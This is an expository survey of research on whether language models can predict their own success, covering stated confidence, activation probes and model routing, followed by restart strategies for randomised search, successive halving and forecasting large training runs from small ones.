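Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on language models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The instructions warned that a failure could have very serious consequences, but did not mention overconfidence. The model separately attempted every task.

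Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of task, also seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

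Barkan and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks, which would have been expensive. They cite other work in which language models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, on trivia and on questions about hand-drawn pictures.

### Learning from failed contracts

The second experiment tested whether the models would make better decisions after seeing some of their own results. Each model was offered the contract described earlier, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, nine times in a row. Each time, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether the program passed. The model could see all earlier offers and results, and had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

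For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model could solve and 193 that none could. They used all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the offers at each point in the sequence were solvable. If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

½*a* − ½*b*.

A perfect judge accepts every solvable task and no others, and earns 50 cents. A model that accepts everything, declines everything or chooses at random earns nothing on average.

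GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the nine offers. It kept accepting too many, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth offer to accept only about half the time, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, with only slight improvements in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% on the ninth offer.

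Profits could rise so much when discrimination hardly improved because a model can earn more by applying a stricter threshold to the same estimates. Suppose a model accepts any task to which it gives more than a 50% chance of success, and that this includes 98% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 4 cents per offer. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents. The higher threshold compensates for estimates that were too high, without any new information about which tasks the model can solve.

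The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Every model could solve the solvable tasks and none could solve the others, so a model could have made perfect decisions by knowing only which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own particular strengths. The experiment left out tasks that only some of the models could solve, where knowing the general difficulty helps less.

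### Whether the decisions follow from the estimates

A model could state a probability and then decide without using it. Barkan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether each model accepted offers when its stated probability was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. They let the threshold vary with the model's profit so far, because a rational agent might take fewer risks after a loss. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a threshold.

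The threshold also shows how much a model dislikes losing. If its profit is *w*, it should be indifferent between accepting and declining when

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *p* is the threshold and *u* is the utility of a given total profit. Set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, and suppose that a model with no profit yet accepts only above 0.6. Then 0.6 + 0.4 · *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is −1.5, and losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much to the model as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. This partly made up for their overconfidence, since it led them to decline some offers that their estimates said were worth taking.

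Every model's utility rose with its profit, which Barkan and colleagues also count as evidence of rationality. But this rise follows from the formula for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the test could not have failed. The evidence that the decisions fitted a threshold is stronger, though the models gave each estimate and decision in the same reply, so a model may have written an estimate and then chosen the decision that matched it.

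In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by measuring confidence separately. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions again with an extra option to decline. The models tended to decline questions on which their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the other influences the researchers tested.

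They also intervened directly in one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called *activations*. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations from 25 questions where the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 where it wasn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations on other questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made the model decline more often. This is good evidence that confidence affects the decision. However, the model could already choose its answer from a list, and confidence in such an answer may differ from an estimate made before a long piece of work.

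### Estimates during long tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks that each required fixing a fault in existing software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command, on each task. After each step, the models estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Four of the ten were set to reason at length before acting.

Most of the models' estimates didn't improve as the models learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The models that reasoned at length did no better than the others, and sometimes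 worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first helped separate these from the rest. But it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. For example, average estimates of 0.85 for future successes and 0.60 for future failures might become 0.95 and 0.90. If individual estimates vary by about 0.1 in either direction, the two groups barely overlap at first but overlap heavily later.

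Several Sonnet models told their successes from their failures much better when Barkan and colleagues asked them to review their finished work. A model may therefore have information about its progress that it doesn't use while working.

### Newer results on terminal tasks

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three newer models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2 is a large model with publicly available weights. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it trained further on terminal tasks. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The estimates in the table are approximate because each is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

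| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task there, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

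Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores for TBLite. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimates and the results, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40. If GLM-5.2 had estimated 73% for every task without reading any of them, it would have scored at most 0.20. The same approach would have given the two smaller models at most 0.25.

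Part of this shortfall comes from overconfidence, which a record of past results could correct. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its estimates would lower the scores to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, still about what a model would score by giving every task the same estimate. Also adjusting the spread of the estimates might improve the scores further. But as they stand, the estimates would do little to help an agent choose which of these tasks to attempt.

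Three models are too few to show whether large models generally judge themselves better than small ones. The results also don't cover the strongest models now available.

### Reading a prediction from a model's activations

A model's activations might contain information about its chances that doesn't appear in its stated estimates. Researchers look for it with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Building one to predict success takes four steps:

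1. Give the model many questions and record its activations after it has read each question but before it writes anything.
2. Let it answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Find weights that give higher totals for the questions it answered correctly.
4. Test the probe on new questions.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found the weights in an especially simple way. They took the difference between the average activations for correctly answered questions and the average for wrongly answered ones. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie from the midpoint of the two averages, measured along the direction of that difference.

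For example, suppose a model has only two activations, which average (4, 2) before correct answers and (2, 1) before wrong ones. The difference between these averages, (2, 1), gives the probe's weights, and their midpoint is (3, 1.5). A new question with activations (4, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, −0.5). The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe predicts a correct answer. Real models have thousands of activations at each stage of processing, but the calculation is the same.

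They trained probes for six models on general trivia and tested them on both trivia and other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model for its confidence and trained a separate predictor that used only the text of the question. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Questions | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
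| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The probe usually did best on unfamiliar subjects that call for factual knowledge. On general trivia, the source of all the training questions, the text-only predictor beat the probe for the other five models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the text-only predictor learned patterns in the trivia questions that don't hold elsewhere, while the probe detects something about the model itself. In support of this, probe scores were especially low on questions that some models answered with "I don't know".

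None of the methods worked well on the word problems, where the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. A model either has learned which country a city is in or hasn't, and its activations could reflect this as soon as it has processed the question. Success on a word problem also depends on calculations that the model hasn't done yet. But these probes were trained only on trivia, so their failure doesn't show that the activations lack useful information about mathematics.

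### How more reasoning affects the prediction

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and coding problems. One of the models they studied, GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how long it reasons. For each setting, they took the model's most frequent answer out of five and trained a probe to predict whether it would be correct. They also trained a more flexible, nonlinear probe, a predictor that used only the question's words, and another that used only its length. The last four columns show AUROC.

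| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe got worse as the model reasoned longer and solved more problems. Since the nonlinear probe did much better at the highest setting, Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there in a form that a simple weighted sum can't pick up. Longer reasoning may also leave more of the outcome to be decided after the probe takes its reading.

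The figures for the highest setting are uncertain. Each AUROC is an average over three sets of problems, one of which has only 30. The model solved 28 of those at the highest setting, so the AUROC for that set depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A separate test on nearly 3,000 competition problems provides better evidence of the decline. In that test, the correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The nonlinear probe did not recover the loss on this test, as its correlation fell to 0.11.

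The competition problems also came with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, much more accurately than they predicted the models' own success rates. At higher settings, GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so the length of its reasoning was a poor predictor of failure.

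### Choosing a model by its predicted success

A probe's prediction can help an agent decide which model should attempt a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated

*p* − *λc*

for each available model and chose the highest. Here *p* is the probability of success according to that model's probe, *c* is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* determines how much cost matters.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If their probabilities of success on an easy problem are 0.90 and 0.95, they score 0.89 and 0.85, so the agent uses the cheap model. If their probabilities on a hard problem are 0.30 and 0.80, they score 0.29 and 0.70, so it uses the expensive one.

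They applied this rule to two smaller models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. On MATH, a large collection of mathematics problems, the rule matched the highest setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 harder problems, it matched the best accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75.

On GSM8K, the rule chose a small mathematics model that solved 94.5% of the problems for $0.34, while the highest setting of GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.4% for $2.40. An agent could save as much by always using the small model, without predicting success for each problem. The savings on the other sets are better evidence of how useful the probes are. But Lugoloobi and colleagues tried many values of *λ* to see what combinations of cost and accuracy were possible. An agent would have to choose *λ* before knowing the results, so it might save less.

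### Whether probes only detect difficult problems

A probe could predict a model's success well by picking up only how hard the question is, without detecting anything about the model's own abilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared probes with simple measures of difficulty on a task where small language models wrote the conclusions that follow from sets of logical premises. A predictor with just four features, including the number of premises and the depth of the reasoning, did better on new types of problem than every probe applied before the model answered.

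The results also depended on how the researchers marked the answers. When they marked an answer correct for containing the right keywords, the probes appeared to work even on new types of problem. But keyword marking partly rewarded answers for their length and wording, which are easier to predict. Stricter marking reduced the share of answers marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

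Activations may still contain useful information, as Villuri and colleagues acknowledge. Their problems were artificial, and the difficulty of such problems depends largely on the number of reasoning steps. Competition mathematics has no such simple measure of difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did, which suggests that the probes detect more than what people find hard. However, the comparison favours the probes because only they were trained on the model's own results.

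A model's output probabilities may also already contain the information that a probe finds. Villuri and colleagues asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89, and a single change to the threshold for answering yes raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model about thirteen times as large, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output probabilities. The task was to judge a given answer, not to predict success in advance, but the results show that a probe should be compared with the model's output probabilities as well as its stated answers.

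Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to predict whether a small model's attempt at a question would succeed. The probe read the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's reasoning, in attempts that had not yet stated an answer. On a first set of logic questions, it had an AUROC of 0.76. On a second set, simple facts about the question, combined with the probabilities of the words the model had written, predicted success about as well as the probe did. But when Kirin controlled for difficulty by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same question, the probe scored the successful one higher 74% of the time.

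Difficulty can't explain that result, because both attempts were at the same question. But it comes from only 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 points even if the pairs are independent. A language model trained to predict success from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was visible in the text. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K.

This control doesn't work for a probe that reads the model's activations before the model writes anything, because those activations are identical for every attempt at the same question. Testing such probes properly requires other comparisons.

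| What else might explain the probe's success | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The problem is hard for everyone | Compare the probe with a predictor that uses the number of steps, people's results and other models' results |
| The model is better at some topics than others | Train a text-only predictor on the same examples and test both on new kinds of problem |
| The model already states or implies its chances | Compare the probe with the model's stated estimates and output probabilities, after correcting their calibration |
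| The marking rewards length or wording | Use problems whose answers a program can check exactly |

The most informative test would use two models and only the problems that exactly one of them solves. A probe on each model would estimate its chance of success, and the model with the higher estimate would be predicted to succeed. Both models face the same problem, so a predictor based only on general difficulty would be right half the time. The probes would also have to beat a text-only predictor that had learned, for instance, that one model is better at geometry. An agent choosing between two strategies faces the same task, because a problem's general difficulty may help it decide whether to make an attempt but not which strategy to use.

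## What a partial attempt reveals, and when to restart

An agent learns something every minute a run continues, even if only that the run hasn't finished. Suppose the solver March_dl04 has worked on a puzzle for five minutes without finding an answer. It could be close to one, or it could be stuck. Which is more likely depends on how long its runs usually take.

### How time without success changes the estimate

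The *hazard rate* is the chance that a run finishes in the next moment, given that it hasn't finished so far. If *T* is the run time in whole minutes, the hazard rate in minute *k* is

*h*(*k*) = P(*T* = *k*) / P(*T* ≥ *k*).

The table shows how many of 1,000 runs finish in each of the first three minutes for three invented solvers, with the hazard rate in brackets.

| Solver | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 |
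|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard | 100 (10%) | 200 (22%) | 300 (43%) |
| Constant hazard | 500 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 125 (50%) |
| Falling hazard | 600 (60%) | 100 (25%) | 30 (10%) |

A solver that works through a fixed list of cases has a rising hazard rate, because each failure leaves fewer cases to check. A solver that guesses at random and keeps no record of its guesses has a constant rate. The rate falls for a solver that tends either to finish quickly or to get stuck.

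Suppose a solution is worth $10 and each minute costs $2. Another minute is worth spending if the hazard rate is above 20% per minute. With the falling hazard, the agent should give up after two minutes, provided the rate stays below 20% from then on. With the constant hazard, it should continue no matter how long it has already waited.

Looking one minute ahead isn't always enough, as the rising hazard example shows. The first minute has a 10% chance of earning $10, and that expected $1 doesn't cover the minute's cost. But if the other 400 runs all finish in the fourth minute, a run takes three minutes on average and earns a net $4. The agent should therefore start, and each minute without success then strengthens the case for continuing.

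A hazard rate can also fall because the agent is learning about the puzzle. Suppose that on half the puzzles in a collection a solver has a 50% chance of finishing in each minute, and on the other half it never finishes. The agent can't tell which kind it has. Its estimate of the chance that the solver will finish in the next minute starts at 25% and drops to 17% after one minute of failure, 10% after two and 6% after three. Restarting the solver wouldn't help, because the puzzle would be the same. Restarting helps only when the delay comes from something that changes between runs, such as the solver's own random choices.

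### Heavy tails in randomised search

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) separated these two causes in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* by running the same solver thousands of times on the same puzzle. Their solvers set one variable at a time and *backtrack* when they reach a contradiction, undoing recent choices and trying others. The researchers made the solvers choose at random among options that looked about equally good.

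One puzzle was a partly filled 11-by-11 grid in which each symbol must appear exactly once in every row and column. Half the runs solved it with at most one backtrack, but 0.5% still hadn't finished after 100,000. Those runs alone add at least 500 backtracks to the average. As the researchers included more runs, the average kept changing erratically, while the median stayed at one. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were still running after a million.

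A distribution like this has a *heavy tail*. The usual definition is that for large *x*, the chance of a run longer than *x* is roughly

P(*T* > *x*) ≈ *Cx*^(−*α*),

where *C* is a constant and *α* is between 0 and 2. The smaller *α* is, the more common very long runs are, and if *α* is 1 or less the average is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated values from 0.10 to 0.67 in eight cases. A real search can't last forever, because there are only finitely many combinations to try, but that limit is usually too far away to matter.

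If the tail follows this formula, a run that has already lasted *x* backtracks has a chance of 1 − 2^(−*α*) of finishing before 2*x*. For the 11-by-11 grid, *α* was about 0.47, so a run that has used 10,000 backtracks has a 28% chance of finishing in the next 10,000. A fresh run has an even chance of finishing with at most one backtrack.

Gomes and colleagues suggest that unlucky early choices cause the long runs. In many puzzles, a few variables largely determine the rest. A solver that sets those variables well at the start finishes almost at once, but one that sets them badly may have to search an enormous number of combinations, none of which can work.

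Some easy puzzles didn't have heavy tails, and neither did any of the puzzles without a solution. Walksat, a solver that repeatedly adjusts a complete set of values, also had no heavy tail on a logistics problem where the backtracking solvers did.

### The best time to cut off a run

Suppose the agent stops every run at time *t* and starts again with new random choices. Each run lasts min(*T*, *t*), the smaller of its natural length and the cutoff, and succeeds with probability P(*T* ≤ *t*). The average number of runs needed is 1/P(*T* ≤ *t*), so the expected total time is

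E[min(*T*, *t*)] / P(*T* ≤ *t*).

Suppose a solver needs either 10 seconds or 10,000 seconds, with equal chance on every run. Without restarts, it takes (10 + 10,000)/2 = 5,005 seconds on average. With a cutoff at 10 seconds, each run lasts 10 seconds and half of them succeed, so the average is 10/0.5 = 20 seconds. With a cutoff at 100 seconds, runs last 55 seconds on average and half still succeed, so the average is 55/0.5 = 110 seconds. With a cutoff below 10 seconds, the solver never succeeds.

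Restarts can also raise the chance of meeting a deadline. With 60 seconds available, a single run has a 50% chance of success. Six 10-second runs have a 98% chance of at least one success, because they fail only if all six are slow.

By the same formula, whether restarting helps the invented solvers depends on how their hazard rate changes over time. The falling-hazard solver takes 1.7 minutes on average if the agent restarts it every minute, and 2 minutes if the agent restarts it every two. The constant-hazard solver takes 2 minutes on average with any cutoff. The rising-hazard solver takes 3 minutes if left alone and 10 if the agent restarts it every minute, because it loses its progress each time.

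Gomes and colleagues tried different cutoffs on a hard planning problem about moving packages between cities.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best of these cutoffs, more than 99% of runs fail. An agent that chose a cutoff only by each run's chance of success would pick 128,000, which takes about 165 times as much total work.

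The original solver, without randomness, took 108 minutes on this problem. The randomised version with restarts took 95 seconds on average. On a circuit-design problem, the original ran for more than 24 hours without finding an answer, and the version with restarts took 165 seconds. On a problem about stacking blocks, which showed no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only reduced the time from 30 minutes to 23.

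Gomes and colleagues also proved that a fixed cutoff *c* removes the heavy tail, as long as some runs finish within it. The search lasts longer than *s* only if every complete run up to that point fails, and the probability of this is roughly P(*T* > *c*) raised to the power *s*/*c*. With a cutoff of 16 and a 0.9% success rate per run, 5,000 backtracks allow about 312 runs, which all fail with probability 0.991^312, or about 6%. The researchers measured about 5%. Without restarts, about 70% of runs were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks.

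These savings depend on knowing a good cutoff. When feasible, Gomes and colleagues found one by running the solver 10,000 times on the same puzzle, which is impractical for someone who only needs to solve it once. They report that good cutoffs tend to be similar for puzzles of the same type, so an agent may be able to reuse one.

### Restarting without knowing the distribution

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out in 1993 what an agent should do with and without this knowledge. If the agent knows the run-time distribution, the best schedule uses the same cutoff every time, because each restart puts the agent back where it began and the cutoff that was best at the start is still best. The agent finds that cutoff by minimizing the formula above.

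An agent that knows nothing about the distribution can use runs of these lengths, in whatever unit of time it likes:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

Whenever the agent has completed two runs of the same length, it follows them with one twice as long. The first fifteen runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. The agent therefore spends eight units of time on each length, so it never spends much less time on the best length than on any other.

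The number of different lengths grows with the logarithm of the total time, and this determines how much extra time the sequence takes because the distribution is unknown. If the best fixed cutoff takes *ℓ* units of time on average, the sequence takes at most about a constant times *ℓ* log *ℓ*. No schedule that has to work for every distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

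In the example with 10 or 10,000 seconds, and a unit of one second, the first run long enough to succeed is the first of length 16. It starts after 64 seconds of shorter runs, all of which fail. The average total time, including later runs, is about 140 seconds. This is seven times as long as with the best cutoff, but far less than the average of 5,005 seconds without restarts.

An agent with partial knowledge of run times can estimate how much time it is losing compared with the best restart strategy. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) expresses the best possible average time, up to a constant factor, as the smallest value of *Q*(*q*)/*q*, where *Q*(*q*) is the time by which a share *q* of runs have finished. In the example, half the runs finish within 10 seconds, which gives 10/0.5 = 20 seconds. An agent can therefore choose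 a good cutoff if it knows what share of runs finish early, even if it knows nothing about the longest runs.

Gomes and colleagues found that the sequence often takes too long in practice. They point out that its guarantee assumes an agent with no information and unlimited time, while most agents have seen similar puzzles and have a deadline. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) studied an intermediate case, in which the agent chooses one restart schedule for a set of puzzles whose run-time distributions may differ.

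### Predicting how much search remains

An agent can often observe signs of progress as well as the time that has passed. A program planning a route, for example, may estimate the distance from its current position to the goal. If this estimate has fallen from 50 to 40 in 1,000 search steps, and the search keeps the same pace, the remaining 40 will take another 4,000 steps.

An agent with a deadline needs to know more than a search's expected remaining time. Suppose one search will certainly take another 5,005 seconds, and another will take either 10 or 10,000 with equal chance. Both have the same expected remaining time, but if the deadline is twenty minutes away, the first has no chance of finishing and the second has a 0.5 chance. Depending on that chance, the agent may need to switch to a faster method, accept a worse plan or start carrying out an unfinished one.

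In *Evaluating Distributional Predictions of Search Time*, Mariasin, Coles and colleagues (2024) use a betting game to show that a more accurate single number can lead to worse decisions than a distribution around a less accurate guess. The agent may pay a stake, and it receives a return if the search finishes within 100 more steps. The search will take either 100 or 101 more steps, with equal probability. One predictor gives a single number that is wrong by at most 1, and the agent treats it as exact. The other starts from a guess that may be wrong by up to 2, but it gives equal probability to each of the five numbers centred on that guess.

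| Stake | Return if the search finishes in time | Average gain with the single number | Average gain with the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.10 |

The distribution lets the agent refuse a doubtful bet when it has a lot to lose and accept the same bet when the stake is small. With only the single number, the agent makes the same choice at any stakes, because it puts the chance of finishing in time at either 0 or 1.

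The researchers then tested real predictors on a standard search method, A*, as it solved sliding-tile puzzles and sorted stacks of pancakes by size. A* is deterministic, so the time remaining in each search was already fixed. The distributions described how long searches on other puzzles had lasted after similar progress. A score of 1 means every bet was right, and 0 means every bet was wrong. The two columns for tiles use different methods of estimating the distance to the goal.

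| Method | Pancakes | Tiles, better distance estimate | Tiles, simpler distance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, as a distribution | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Similar predictor, as a single number | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Never betting | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The distribution did much better than the single number, but on the tile puzzles it was only modestly better than never betting. A different single-number predictor, based on the average remaining time in the training puzzles, also scored between 0.87 and 0.90. On the pancake puzzles, a neural network had the smallest error in predicting how far the search had got, yet it scored only 0.84 in the game.

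### Keeping the better half

An agent training a machine-learning model can test the unfinished model at any point and plot its error against training time. This plot is called a *learning curve*. If the agent is choosing among many possible settings for the training program, it can compare their learning curves and stop the runs that look poor.

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed a simple way to do this called *successive halving*. With eight candidates and 24 hours of computing, it works as follows:

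1. Train all eight for one hour each and keep the four with the lowest error.
2. Train those four for another two hours each and keep the best two.
3. Train those two for another four hours each and choose the better one.

Each round takes eight hours. The winner gets seven hours of training, compared with three if the agent had divided the time equally. Jamieson and Talwalkar compared successive halving with standard methods on several real training problems, and it typically reached similar accuracy about ten times as fast.

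Learning curves can cross, so an early comparison can eliminate the candidate that would have done best in the end. The next table gives invented error rates for four candidates. The agent has 16 hours. Successive halving trains each candidate for two hours, then trains the best two for another four hours each.

| Candidate | Error after 2 hours | Error after 6 hours | Error after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
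| A | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| B | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 22% | 19% |
| D | 38% | 16% | 8% |

After two hours the agent drops C and D. After six hours it chooses B, although D would have been slightly better by then and would eventually have had about half B's error.

Jamieson and Talwalkar work out when an early comparison is safe. Suppose every candidate's error after time *t* is within *γ*(*t*) of its final value. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once *γ*(*t*) is less than half the difference between their final errors. If the figures after 20 hours are final, B and D differ by 7 points, so their order is certain once both are less than 3.5 points from their final errors. After two hours, D is still 30 points from its final error.

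Successive halving will find the best candidate if the budget is large enough, but the required budget depends on *γ*, which the agent usually doesn't know. A curve that has been flat for hours could still fall. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that without some limit on how slowly the curves settle, an agent can never rule out a candidate or confirm that it has found the best one.

One response is to vary how early the agent starts dropping candidates. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) runs successive halving several times with different starting budgets, keeping a third of the candidates at each cut instead of half. If a candidate can get at most 81 units of training, the most aggressive run starts 81 candidates with one unit each, while the most cautious gives five candidates all 81 units each. A slow starter can win in the cautious run if it is among the five. Like the restart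 sequence of Luby and his colleagues, this divides time among several cutoffs because the agent doesn't know which is best. Hyperband was 5 to 30 times as fast as popular methods that choose new settings from the results of earlier ones.

An agent can also *extrapolate* each curve by fitting a formula to its early part. Suppose D's error was 71% after one hour and 38% after two. The formula *a* + *b*/*t* fits both points if *a* = 5 and *b* = 66, and it predicts 8.3% after 20 hours, so an agent using it would keep D. But the formula *a* + *b*/√*t* also fits both points, and it predicts an impossible −16%. Li and colleagues warn that such methods can perform much worse when the curves don't have the assumed shape.

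### Small training runs as forecasts of large ones

Training a large language model costs so much that developers often train small ones first to compare designs or collections of training text. Training a small model is a separate, cheaper computation, so it isn't quite a partial attempt at training the large one. The developers have to assume that what works for small models also works for large ones.

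In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results on 46 tests of language models, such as answering questions about a passage. They checked whether test scores improve in a regular way as models get better at predicting text, which would make it possible to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Scores improved this way on only 18 tests (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

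The pattern can also depend on how researchers run the experiment. Two earlier projects shared ten tests, and the trends differed on three of them. On one of those three, one project's models were too similar in quality to show a trend. The 39% therefore partly reflects current practice, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't measure how often small runs lead to the right decision, because an agent choosing between two options only needs to know which will do better.

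*Decision accuracy* measures this directly. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines it as how often, of two data sets, the one that produces the better small model also produces the better large model. Guessing gives 50%. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), a study of more than 20,000 training runs, found that when small models were trained in the usual way, their results put data sets in only roughly the same order as large models' results did, with a correlation below 0.75. Agreement improved when the researchers made each training step change the small models much less than usual.

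Small models may also contain useful information that their test scores hide. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that these scores are often noisy or no better than guessing. Suppose two small models both get a question wrong, but one gives the right answer a probability of 0.24 and the other 0.12. They score the same, although the first is closer to being right. *DataDecide* (2025) found that at most of the small sizes, the probability of the right answer predicted the better data set at least as well as any other measure tested. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models did no better than guessing on two tests, yet their errors correlated strongly with those of large models.

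The newest results concern changes to a model's design, with the training text held fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. They fitted the formula

*loss* = *ε* + *a*/*p*^*b* + *c*/*d*^*k*,

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, no pattern was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions. Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A single badly tuned small run can therefore make a good design look poor.

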